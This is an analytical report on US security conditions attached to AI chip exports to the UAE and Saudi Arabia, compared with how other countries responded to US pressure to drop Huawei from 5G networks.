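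Humain's pledge is one executive's public description of a private guarantee, and it covers only the company's purchases from Huawei. It does not bind the Saudi government, which uses Huawei's cloud, or the phone companies that use Huawei's 5G equipment. The pledge also cost Humain little because the company was only a few months old and did not have to scrap existing equipment, whereas G42 says it had to scrap billions of dollars' worth.

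Amin's pledge, as reported, does not cover other Chinese companies, and Humain has since worked closely with one. In September 2026 it introduced humain-m3, an Arabic language model it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). The model has 428 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is based on MiniMax's own M3 model, with further training on more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of Arabic material. Humain said the model averaged 89.37 per cent on seven Arabic benchmarks and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*.

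This does not break the promise about Huawei, and the risk may be modest. A company that holds a model's parameters can run it on its own machines without a connection to the developer, which is safer than storing government records with a Chinese cloud provider. The risk would be greater if MiniMax had trained the model on Humain's American chips, because a Chinese developer would then have used hardware that Washington restricts for China. It is unclear from public accounts where the model was trained.

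Humain seems to care little about which country a model comes from. Middle East AI News described its strategy as making models interchangeable, so that customers can switch to whichever performs best while the computing hardware and security systems stay the same. A US demand to avoid Chinese models would probably be harder to enforce than the one about Huawei servers, because Humain evidently found a Chinese developer whose model suited it better than the American alternatives.

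The Saudi government has been open about its interest in Chinese technology. *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that at the end of August 2026 a senior Saudi official praised a "great wave" of Chinese scientific innovation, and it also covers Chinese robotaxis and factories in the kingdom. *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (Al-Monitor, 2026) presents humain-m3 as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships. The State Department approved the F-35 sale two weeks after humain-m3 appeared.

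### Why G42 gave up Huawei when the UAE would not

No Emirati official has publicly compared G42's decision with the 2021 refusal over the national phone network, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

One obvious difference is size, since Etisalat and du would have had to replace a national network without cutting off their customers. The alternatives also differed. The UAE could buy the Rafale instead of the F-35, whereas G42 told Bloomberg in 2024 that it wanted to work with the world's most sophisticated AI companies, which were American.

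The penalty for refusing was also different. When the UAE left the F-35 talks, it lost the F-35 but kept everything else, including its US bases and its existing American aircraft. G42 faced punitive measures that could have ended its existing business with American companies. In the simple model, a threat like that lowers the value of the buyer's outside option. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American chips are worth 60 to G42, that it loses 20 by cutting Chinese ties, and that its next best option is worth 45. It refuses, because accepting is worth only 40. If refusal also brings a blacklisting that takes away 15, the outside option is worth 30, and G42 accepts.

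G42 may also have given up less than the example assumes. If Sheikh Tahnoun could keep the Chinese investments by moving them to Lunate, the loss might fall from 20 to 10. G42 would then accept even without a threat, since 50 is more than 45, and its agreement would be weaker evidence that conditions work.

Pride probably played a part too. G42 agreed in secret, and Peng presented the choice as one that a "commercial company" had to make, so the country's ruler could let the company give way without appearing to do so himself. The F-35 terms, by contrast, would have restricted how a sovereign state used its own air force, and the press was reporting on the dispute while the two governments negotiated.

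The contrast supports Farrell and Newman's argument about hubs, which predicts larger concessions on chips than on phone networks. It fits Kuik's theory of hedging at least as well, because the concession did not extend beyond G42. e& later added Huawei software to its core network, and CSIS urged US officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing about other AI companies' Chinese ties. Drezner's theory explains less, since the US and Emirati governments were about equally friendly on both occasions. If anything, relations were worse in 2022, when they were quarrelling over sanctions on Russia and Houthi attacks, than when the F-35 talks began.

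### Applying the four tests

Both companies accepted their conditions. Whether they carried them out is harder to judge, because companies or unnamed sources supply most of the evidence.

| Claim | Who made it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G42 scrapped its Chinese hardware | G42 | Microsoft's staff watched some of the removal |
| 42XFund left China entirely | The fund | Bloomberg's sources said five months later that it still had Chinese stakes |
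| G42's safeguards prevent diversion | G42 | Commerce promised to monitor compliance but has published no findings |
| Humain will not buy from Huawei | Humain's chief executive | None public |
| G42 passed missile-related technology to Huawei in 2022 | Unnamed sources in the *Financial Times* | None public; G42 denies it |

There is fairly good evidence that G42 passes the second test on hardware, but it is doubtful whether it passes on investments. Humain has probably complied, because a breach would have brought little benefit while American chips were on their way. However, its promise is so recent and narrow that compliance proves little.

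The third test gives a weaker result than the formal arrangements suggest. Commerce had the right to inspect G42 under its licences, but outsiders cannot see what the inspectors found. The most detailed accounts come from G42 itself and from a company that owns part of it. G42 has also begun to help write the standards, announcing an "Assurance Compute Framework" in February 2026 as part of a State Department programme on the security of AI supply chains. G42's experience may well give it useful ideas about safeguards, but it would also benefit from rules that it finds easy to meet.

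Enforcement looked strongest in 2025. The administration held back chips that Nvidia was eager to sell, even though this somewhat hindered its own plan to spread American AI abroad. It also left G42 out of the first licences. But it took no public action over Lunate, and it is unclear how much of the delay was about China.

By the summer of 2026 the United States needed the UAE more. The UAE was a vocal supporter of the war against Iran, and Emirati leaders were complaining about slow chip deliveries. The July rule removed the security conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. According to Just Security, the UAE made no visible concession on its ties with China in return, although Emirati officials had reportedly promised that US investors would come to own most of G42. In November, Commerce restored some limits on remote use by Chinese firms through a worldwide rule.

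The conditions on G42's November 2025 approval ended after less than eight months, probably before most of the chips had arrived. Neither G42's behaviour under those conditions nor Raimondo's "one strike" warning was properly tested.

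## What the chip agreements and rules require

The United States has set its terms for Gulf chip buyers in regulations, individual licences, a company contract and two government agreements. The regulations are public, but most of the conditions are in the licences and the contract, which are secret. The government agreements are public only as summaries, which omit nearly everything needed to tell whether someone has broken the agreements.

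### Licences and the Microsoft agreement

The 2023 licence requirement still applied to Saudi Arabia when The Japan Times (2025) reported on it. According to the law firm Covington, Commerce enforces the requirement for its country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and both Gulf states were in D:4, the missile technology group.

An exporter that ships without a licence breaks US law, and the licence requirement has no end date. It does not bind buyers directly, so a Gulf company does not breach it by using Huawei equipment. The individual licences contain the conditions on buyers.

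The best-known terms are G42's, which CSIS saw. They barred certain users by limiting dealings with blacklisted parties. If G42 broke the terms, the US Commerce Department could withdraw the licence or refuse the next one, and could still threaten to blacklist G42 itself.

Under the agreement that accompanied its 2024 investment in G42, Microsoft polices G42's compliance with limits on surveillance and on sharing with other governments. Microsoft described the agreement as binding and backed by the US and UAE governments. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that it gave Microsoft a right to audit how G42 used the technology, and that Microsoft took a seat on G42's board. Microsoft can probably see more from the inside than a visiting official could, but it would also have to start any action over a breach, against a company it partly owns.

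### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It required a licence or an exception to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. On 13 May, just before President Trump's visit to the Gulf, his administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement staff not to apply it, so its safety and security terms never bound anyone.

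Gulf buyers gained little from the withdrawal at the time, because the 2023 requirement still applied to them. Commerce had not formally repealed the rule as of July 2026, according to Covington. That month Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to write a replacement, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Commerce also published a warning on 13 May 2025 about training AI models for Chinese companies. An exporter may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This still applies in the UAE, but it is narrow and depends on what the exporter knows. A chip seller may not know what a customer's customer in Abu Dhabi is training.

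### The agreements with the two governments

The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes the US-UAE framework, also from May 2025, in four paragraphs. It mentions "a set of joint commitments" but doesn't list them. The United States promised to help launch a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which would meet "robust US security standards". The two governments were to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The published text includes no penalty for a breach and no end date.

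According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE committed to "stringent measures" against diversion. The two governments would also improve know-your-customer checks, in which a provider identifies its customers before serving them. Only large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers would get the campus's computing power. If applied strictly, these terms would make remote access by Chinese firms much harder. But neither government has published what the checks consist of or who approves the providers.

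According to the White House, as quoted by KSL, the UAE also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to US ones and to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. An auditor could check the investment promise by comparing megawatts, but the security promises have no such measure. That may be one reason Commerce pressed the UAE on its investments when the department held back chips later that year.

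The Saudi agreement of November 2025 is even vaguer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) gives it one sentence, which promises access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The White House had no further details to offer when the reporter Alexandra Kelley asked. The joint statement by the two foreign ministers, published in Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, covers chip supply, investment and the kingdom's land and energy, but sets no conditions on either side.

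People familiar with the matter told The Japan Times they expected that, under the accord, the United States would look favourably on export applications up to a negotiated volume of chips. By their account, the United States made the firmest promise in the agreement. The security terms for Humain are in the company's export approval, and the U.S. Commerce Department did not publish them.

### The July 2026 rule

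On 10 July 2026 Commerce moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, to A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies.

The UAE's removal from D:4 would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips. According to the Federal Register text, Commerce prevented this in two ways. For the most powerful chips, it relied on the worldwide wording left over from the Diffusion Rule. For less powerful ones, it added the UAE by name to the list of destinations that need a licence. A rule that the administration promised to rescind is now the legal basis for controlling the most powerful chips in the UAE. If Commerce repeals that rule, it will probably need new wording to keep control over Emirati buyers.

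An exporter can export the chips without a licence only if the company receiving them and all the end users are on a list of approved entities. Some of these entities may also receive other goods, such as military items and satellites, under the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception, which replaces individual licences with standing conditions on certification, notification and record-keeping.

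| On the list | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | No date |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No date |

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The government's approval does not extend to state-owned corporations or to its contractors, and e& and du, the phone operators that use Huawei, are not on the list. Other firms can apply, and the commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no part in that decision.

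Commerce wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX, the investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun heads. It gave no reason for singling out MGX. The statement is in the rule's introduction and not in the regulation itself, so MGX's transactions still need individual review, as Morgan Lewis points out.

Commerce attached very few conditions to the approvals. The rule does not mention Huawei or require anyone to test models, report incidents or limit training runs. It sets no cap on the number of chips, although G42's November 2025 licence was limited to 35,000. The STA conditions do not apply to G42's chips either. For example, an exporter sending a thermal camera to a Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi under STA must meet certification and notification requirements that do not apply to a shipment of chips for G42.

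The remaining protection comes from older rules on end uses and end users, which approved entities must still obey. Chinese-headquartered companies in the UAE still need a licence to receive the chips, and the warning about training models for Chinese military intelligence still applies. But Just Security argues that Commerce had used G42's licences to limit remote access by Chinese firms, so those limits ended with the licences, until the worldwide rule of November 2026 restored some of them. Commerce did not say whether the old conditions still cover the chips that G42 received under them.

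Commerce expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods that the July rule covers, and estimates that this will save $950 in paperwork. But each application also let officials ask who would use the goods. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former Commerce official as saying that there will no longer be room for debate within the administration over licences for companies like G42.

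### What G42 has to become

G42 and Core42 are the only companies on the list whose approval has an expiry date. It "shall automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce issues a notice first. Morgan Lewis puts the expiry 270 days after 6 April 2027, which must be a mistake, because that date is already 270 days after the rule took effect.

In the introduction to the rule, Commerce added that if the two companies fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. It did not define the phrase. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean having a US headquarters. The Emirati promise of majority US ownership, which The Jerusalem Post also reported, suggests a stricter meaning. Registering a company in an American state might also satisfy the wording, and would be by far the cheapest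 option.

The choice matters because Sheikh Tahnoun could keep control of a company that only moved its registration or head office. Commerce used "U.S.-headquartered" for Amazon and the others in the same rule, so it may have meant something more for G42, or the drafting may have been loose. The binding part of the regulation does not mention becoming American, so on a strict reading G42 would lose its status in April even after a change of ownership, unless Commerce acted.

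On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another possibility was a new vehicle set up in the United States. Nobody had made a final decision, and G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions. Microsoft, the US private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund Mubadala already own stakes in G42.

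American ownership would give some of the protection of a security condition, because directors and majority owners in the United States would answer to US courts and have more to lose from a scandal over Chinese access. But it would not provide for on-site inspections. American shareholders would also profit from renting out as many chips as possible, and could lobby Washington against new limits more effectively than an Emirati company can.

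### The case for the rule and against it

Commerce justified the rule partly by the war with Iran, writing that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign that began in February 2026. It also cited decades of cooperation against Iran's allies and Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI data centres with investment in American ones. Commerce also cited the UAE's own export controls, the only one of these reasons that bears directly on whether the chips will stay out of Chinese hands.

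The US government can reasonably argue that it has not given up control. Most Emirati firms still need licences, and the American companies on the list have strong reasons to obey US law. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, testified that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let US officials confirm that nobody was using its Emirati clusters in breach of export rules. But the July rule does not require G42 to keep the system running. G42's best reason to do so is that Commerce weighs an applicant's compliance record, and the company may have to apply in 2027.

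Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported, based on three former officials and two other people, that career staff at Commerce had warned against giving the UAE this access. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised those warnings in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that the UAE has long been a hub for smuggling controlled technology to China and the Middle East, and that it is the only A:5 country outside the international regimes that coordinate export controls. She also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that intercepted communications showed China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms. She asked Lutnick, among other things, whether the department had analysed the risk of the Chinese military gaining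 access to G42's chips, and requested copies of any analysis.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* points out that India, like the UAE, became a Major Defense Partner before it entered A:5. This precedent only partly helps the UAE, because India has accepted obligations that the UAE has not. The UAE is the only A:5 member outside the regimes, so India must belong to at least one.

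Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, raised perhaps the strongest objection. He acknowledged that the UAE had been a great partner over Iran but said this did not show that it could keep a data centre secure. If Washington grants chip access as thanks for help in a war, other buyers may conclude that they can do it favours instead of meeting the conditions.

The dispute over MGX concerns financial ties to the Trump family. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token tied to the dollar. The token's issuer is World Liberty Financial, a Trump family company in which a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoun holds 49 per cent. The payment brought the new token substantial business, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. Warren called the rule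 "corrupt". She put the president's gain from the sale of the 49 per cent stake at $263 million in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

The White House denies any conflict of interest, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its defence that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children. At the February hearing, Helberg rejected the accusation's premise that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying that Washington wants to export AI chips. CNBC correctly noted that nothing in the rule shows that the crypto dealings influenced it, but this is weak evidence because no agency would write such an influence into a regulation.

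The war explains the timing of the rule better than the investment by Sheikh Tahnoun's side does. That investment came a year and a half before the rule, while the UAE approached the White House directly after the war began, according to the *Wall Street Journal* account in The Jerusalem Post. But the war does not explain why Commerce singled out MGX, an investment company. MGX backs OpenAI and Anthropic and could plausibly want servers for its own projects, so there may be an ordinary reason, and Commerce could settle much of the argument by stating it.

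Congress has not changed the outcome. In February 2026 Senator Warren introduced a resolution that condemned the earlier chip sales to the UAE and called for reversing them, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). Five months later the Commerce Department went much further than those sales.

### Saudi Arabia's position

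Freifeld reported in July 2026 that neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel was in Country Group A:5, and the list of approved entities covers only the UAE. Humain still needed individual licences at the time, with the conditions that Commerce attached in November 2025.

Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template for other Gulf states. A Saudi version would not cover Huawei's cloud in Riyadh or Humain's work with MiniMax. It would make Humain's promise about Huawei legally binding only if Commerce added a term that it left out for the UAE.

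### The documents and the four tests

| Document | Main requirement | Who checks | After a breach | Ends | Text public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 licence requirement | Exporter needs a licence | Commerce | Exporter faces penalties | No date; UAE exemptions since July 2026 | Yes |
| G42's licences | Inspections, reporting, no free dealing with blacklisted parties | Commerce | Loss of licence, possible blacklisting | Not needed for new chips since July 2026 | No |
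| Microsoft–G42 agreement | No surveillance use, no sharing without permission | Microsoft | Microsoft must act | Not known | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Licence or exception for top chips worldwide | Commerce | Not enforced | Not formally repealed | Yes |
| US-UAE framework | Prevent diversion, match investment | Joint working group | None published | No date | Summary only |
| US-Saudi agreement | Protect US technology | Not stated | None published | No date | Summary only |
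| July 2026 rule | Recipient and users on approved list | Commerce | Older export rules apply; Commerce can change the list | April 2027 for G42 and Core42 | Yes |

Both Gulf governments accepted these terms, so the first test is easily met. Their acceptance is less significant than the Emirati refusal over the F-35 would suggest, because the published promises are so general that they committed the governments to little. The exceptions are G42's licences and its agreement with Microsoft, which contained substantive commitments.

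The best evidence on whether the terms are being carried out concerns investment. The UAE's trade minister told Bloomberg in July that his country was ahead of schedule on its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to TNW. That is the government's own claim, and it has no bearing on security. The public cannot judge whether Gulf companies are keeping the security terms because it has not seen most of those terms.

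Washington may now see more of G42's clusters than before, if the monitoring system works as Helberg described, but it has given up the legal right to demand such access as a condition of each new licence.

The fourth test depends largely on what happens in April 2027, when G42's approval lapses unless officials act. That makes this condition much easier to enforce than most, which require the supplier to do something unpleasant when the buyer falls short, a step Washington has often preferred not to take. The threat is weaker than it looks because G42 would keep any chips it bought in the previous nine months and could still apply for licences after the deadline. If Commerce extends the approval with G42's ownership unchanged, the condition will have failed as others did when they became inconvenient to the United States. If Commerce lets the approval lapse while Washington still needs Emirati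 help against Iran, that would be the strongest evidence so far that Washington will enforce a chip condition even when doing so hurts its other interests.

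## How other countries answered US pressure over Huawei

Many governments outside the Gulf also kept using Huawei when Washington asked them not to. If Emirati and Saudi leaders acted much like other governments in their position, their choices about phone networks depended on the terms they faced, and different terms could change those choices. If they resisted US pressure more than similar governments did, Washington should expect more trouble from them over AI chips too.

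### Which governments restricted Huawei

The largest comparison, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, is *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023). It used news reports to place 70 of the world's larger economies on a four-step scale of how they treated Huawei in 5G as of 15 October 2021. Eighteen used Huawei without apparent restrictions, 23 were open to it, and 23 had restricted it or had operators that avoided it. Six had banned it: Australia, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

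All five Gulf monarchies in the sample (Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) are in the full-use group. Five countries picked at random from the 70 would all be in that group only about once in 1,400 tries, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. But a country could be in the group only if its 5G network was running or nearly ready, and Gulf operators built theirs early. Algeria's three main operators all had deals with Huawei, but the country is classed only as open because it was still concentrating on 4G. The two accepting groups together contain 41 of the 70 countries, and five picked at random would all be among them about once in 16 tries, so on that measure the Gulf looks only somewhat unusual.

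The researchers then tested three explanations with ordered logistic regression, a method for ranked outcomes with no fixed distance between ranks. Dependence on American protection explained the outcomes best. The table gives their estimates for countries at the two extremes of each measure, with the other security measures held at their averages.

| Tie to the United States | Chance of full use | Chance of a full ban |
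|---|---|---|
| Not an ally or partner / ally or partner | 41% / 20% | 2% / 6% |
| Fewest US troops / most US troops | 44% / 5% | 2% / 25% |
| No US arms / highest US share of arms imports | 31% / 8% | 4% / 18% |

A ten-percentage-point rise in the American share of a country's arms imports raised the odds of a stricter stance on Huawei by about a fifth. A formal alliance was the weakest of the three predictors. The threat from China explained less. Distance from Beijing made no clear difference, but countries with bigger economies and military budgets were stricter, possibly because they can better withstand Chinese retaliation. Trade explained the least. Countries that got more of their imports from China were somewhat more accepting of Huawei, but exports to China and trade with the United States had no clear effect.

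Because the sample had only 70 countries, the researchers tested each explanation in a separate model, so the troop result does not control for national wealth or trade with China. They also did not measure how much Huawei equipment each country already had. The published coefficients probably come from a six-step version of the scale that the researchers ran as a check, since they are listed with five thresholds between steps and a four-step scale has only three.

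A bigger weakness is that the scale records what governments and operators announced more than what operators had installed. Germany counts as restrictive because of a 2021 law that failed to reduce the Chinese share of its 5G equipment, which Rühlig and Turcsányi (2023), in *Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe's 5G Infrastructure*, put at 59 per cent. Spain counts as restrictive because its biggest operator chose Ericsson and Nokia, but in October 2026 it was still keeping Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026). Saudi Arabia counts as a full user, although its biggest operator also chose Ericsson and Nokia, alongside Huawei. A scale based on equipment would probably make the Gulf look less unusual.

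Li (2024), in *Technology War Frontier*, also finds that arms transfers are pivotal, and that worry about economic dependence matters more than a trade imbalance with China. The paper is a master's thesis, so it adds only modest support. Neither study can show the direction of causation, since Washington may sell more weapons to governments that already agree with it about China.

The security explanation fits the Gulf monarchies badly. They buy American weapons and host American forces, so they should have been among the stricter governments. The explanation also fits some US treaty allies in Asia badly. South Korea, which hosts American troops, said it would not interfere with its operators' choices, and the Philippines and Thailand are in the full-use group.

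### Britain changes its mind

In January 2020 the British government rejected American calls for a full ban on Huawei, despite US warnings that intelligence sharing was at risk. It planned to keep Huawei out of the core and to cap its share of the access network, which connects users to the core, at 35 per cent. In May, Washington barred chipmakers that use American technology from making Huawei's chips. British officials then had to consider which chips Huawei would use instead and whether it could keep supplying equipment.

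The government reversed itself in July, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and telling operators to remove the rest by 2027. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reported that the American sanctions had spurred the decision, which ministers expected to delay 5G by up to two years. Conservative members of parliament were also rebelling over Huawei, so the chip controls may not have been the whole reason. But Britain had been just as close an ally in January, so the alliance does not explain the change, whereas Washington had since made Huawei a worse option.

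The UK has enforced its Huawei removal deadlines, but flexibly. It eased two interim deadlines for a small number of operators and kept the final one. BT, the former state monopoly, still missed the extended deadline of the end of 2023 for removing Huawei equipment from its core network, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. Operators that fail to comply risk fines of up to 10 per cent of annual revenue, or £100,000 a day, but there is no public sign that BT paid one.

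The UK's final deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks is the end of 2027. BT's technology chief says the company has removed Huawei from its 5G radio network and largely from its 4G network (*BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit*, The Mainstream, 2026). Vodafone told Data Center Dynamics that it would finish by mid-2027, though the work had "slowed us down considerably". *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the replacement has taken longer than the industry expected.

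The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, collects progress data on the 35 providers under government orders and reports to the responsible minister. When asked in March 2026 whether the four biggest operators had breached the orders, Ofcom replied that it did not hold that information but the ministry would (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The operators are probably complying, but the public evidence is mostly their own statements.

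### Germany gives up what it had already given up

European Union governments agreed on non-binding guidance for 5G security in January 2020 but applied it very differently. Sweden banned Chinese equipment from critical parts of its 5G network. France issued licences lasting only three to eight years, which discouraged operators from buying equipment they might have to remove. Hungary stayed open to Huawei.

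Germany, the EU's largest telecoms market, put off deciding whether to exclude Huawei. The US ambassador, Richard Grenell, threatened to stop sharing intelligence. *The "Huawei Saga" in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) concludes that this threat proved empty. China's ambassador threatened "consequences" if Germany excluded Huawei, clearly alluding to German carmakers' sales in China. A 2021 German law allowed an exclusion only if the chancellery and three ministries agreed. Rühlig and Turcsányi found that only 30.8 per cent of Germans wanted 5G cooperation with China, about the average across 11 European countries, so public opinion does not explain the delay.

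In July 2024 the German government signed contracts with the three main operators. The texts are secret, but ministers announced the main terms. The operators must remove critical Chinese components from their core networks by the end of 2026, and Chinese technology from the software that manages their radio networks by 2029.

Rühlig considers this largely symbolic. The operators had already removed almost all Chinese equipment from their public core networks, so they should easily meet this month's deadline. The second step changes software but leaves the antennas in place, and it is usually read as leaving Chinese software running in the base stations too. He expects the Chinese share of radio equipment to stay around 60 per cent until at least 2028. He adds that 5G moves sensitive functions out of the core and towards the masts, so removing Chinese equipment from the core protects less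 than it used to.

German operators had lobbied hard against stricter limits on Huawei. Vodafone's German chief warned of a delay of up to five years, and Deutsche Telekom spoke of "Armageddon", although its American subsidiary had built a 5G network without Huawei. Deutsche Telekom also arranged to stockpile Huawei parts in Europe in case of American sanctions. The German government owns about 30 per cent of the company, so, like the Emirati and Saudi governments, it had a stake in an operator it was supposed to restrain.

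Germany may go further. In November 2026 Telecompaper's *German Weekly* cited a report in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the interior ministry was preparing to ban Chinese network technology. dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), an AI-assisted article and so a weak source, says a draft security catalogue would class every function of a 5G base station as critical. That would cover the equipment that the 2024 contracts exempted, but Rühlig warns that operators could use those contracts to demand compensation. The European Commission proposed a 36-month removal deadline in January 2026, and EU governments have asked for a more flexible one, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

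### Turkey loses the F-35

Turkey is the clearest case of Washington carrying out a threat against a partner, though the dispute was over Russian missiles, not Huawei. Turkey was helping to build the F-35 when it bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system that US officials believed would collect data on the jet. Washington offered several times to move Turkey to the front of the queue for American Patriot missiles, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019). Turkey took the S-400 anyway, and on 17 July 2019 the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme.

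The Turkish Foreign Ministry called the American security claim baseless and complained that Washington had not answered its proposal for a working group with NATO. Turkey kept the missiles, although President Erdoğan says it had invested $1.4 billion in the jet.

Congress then barred F-35 sales to Turkey while it has the S-400, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*. This law may have mattered more in the long run than Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. President Trump is friendly with Erdoğan, and his administration has looked for ways to sell him the jets, as ABC News reported in *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). But he could not drop the condition by changing a regulation, which is what the Commerce Department did with G42's licences.

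On 1 December 2026 Trump said that Turkey had "agreed to get rid of the 400" and would get the F-35. Two days later Turkish defence officials said only that talks would continue. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said Trump could decide once the missiles had gone to another country. Turkey wants its original order of 100 aircraft on the original terms, and Congress could still object. If Turkey does give up the missiles, the penalty will have taken seven years to work. A supplier of AI chips could not wait that long, because a buyer could train many generations of models in that time.

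Turkey has been in talks since July about passing its S-400 missiles to the UAE, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026). *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) notes that nobody has officially confirmed the UAE as the destination and that the UAE still wants the F-35. Saudi Arabia's defence minister denied that his country was considering taking the missiles, according to his Greek counterpart. If the UAE put them into service and the United States still sold it the jet, Washington would be waiving for the UAE the condition it had enforced against Turkey.

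### Ethiopia keeps Huawei

Ethiopia is not a US ally and does not rely on American protection, so it had much less to lose than Turkey from the American threat to cut intelligence sharing and military ties. In April 2021 Ethiopia's state telecom operator expanded Huawei's role in its 4G network and announced plans to build 5G with the company.

No US penalty against Ethiopia over Huawei has become public. Washington ended the country's duty-free access to the US market in 2022 because of the war in Tigray. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), the Huawei partnership raised the Ethiopian operator's 4G capacity by 70 per cent, and ZTE also has a strong position in the country. The same paper estimates that Huawei built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks and leads 5G expansion in about thirty African markets. African governments chose Chinese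 suppliers for their good equipment, fast construction and financing that Western competitors would not match.

The United States has sometimes offered rewards where its threats were weak. Christie and colleagues note that Ecuador's main operator chose Nokia in March 2021, after the United States offered to help pay off the country's debt to China.

### Testing the predictions

Evidence from other countries supports the first prediction, that conditions fail when the buyer has a good substitute. Governments were stricter on Huawei when they relied on American troops and weapons, which are hard to replace, while trade with the United States, which is easier to replace, made no clear difference. In Britain the condition succeeded after the substitute got worse. Turkey fits the prediction less well because it gave up a stealth jet that nobody else would sell it. It may have valued its autonomy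 more or expected Washington to relent.

There is little evidence on the second prediction, that conditions fail when breaches are hard to see. Germany's secret contracts concern management software, which outsiders cannot easily inspect, but the deadline for removing it is still three years away.

The third prediction, that conditions fail when the supplier wants the deal too, has mixed support. The threat to stop sharing intelligence was as empty in Germany as in the Gulf, probably for the same reason. Turkey was the exception. Washington punished it even though doing so hurt the US too, and Congress then made the penalty hard to reverse.

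Five of the six countries with full bans were US treaty allies, which gives some support to Drezner's view that friends concede more readily. But Germany, the Philippines and Thailand were also allies and did not impose full bans. Farrell and Newman's theory explains Britain best, since Washington used its control over chipmaking technology to weaken Huawei, which sells phone networks. Partial concessions are common even among close allies, so the Emirati ones are not strong evidence for Kuik's theory of hedging in particular.

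### Regional character or ordinary incentives

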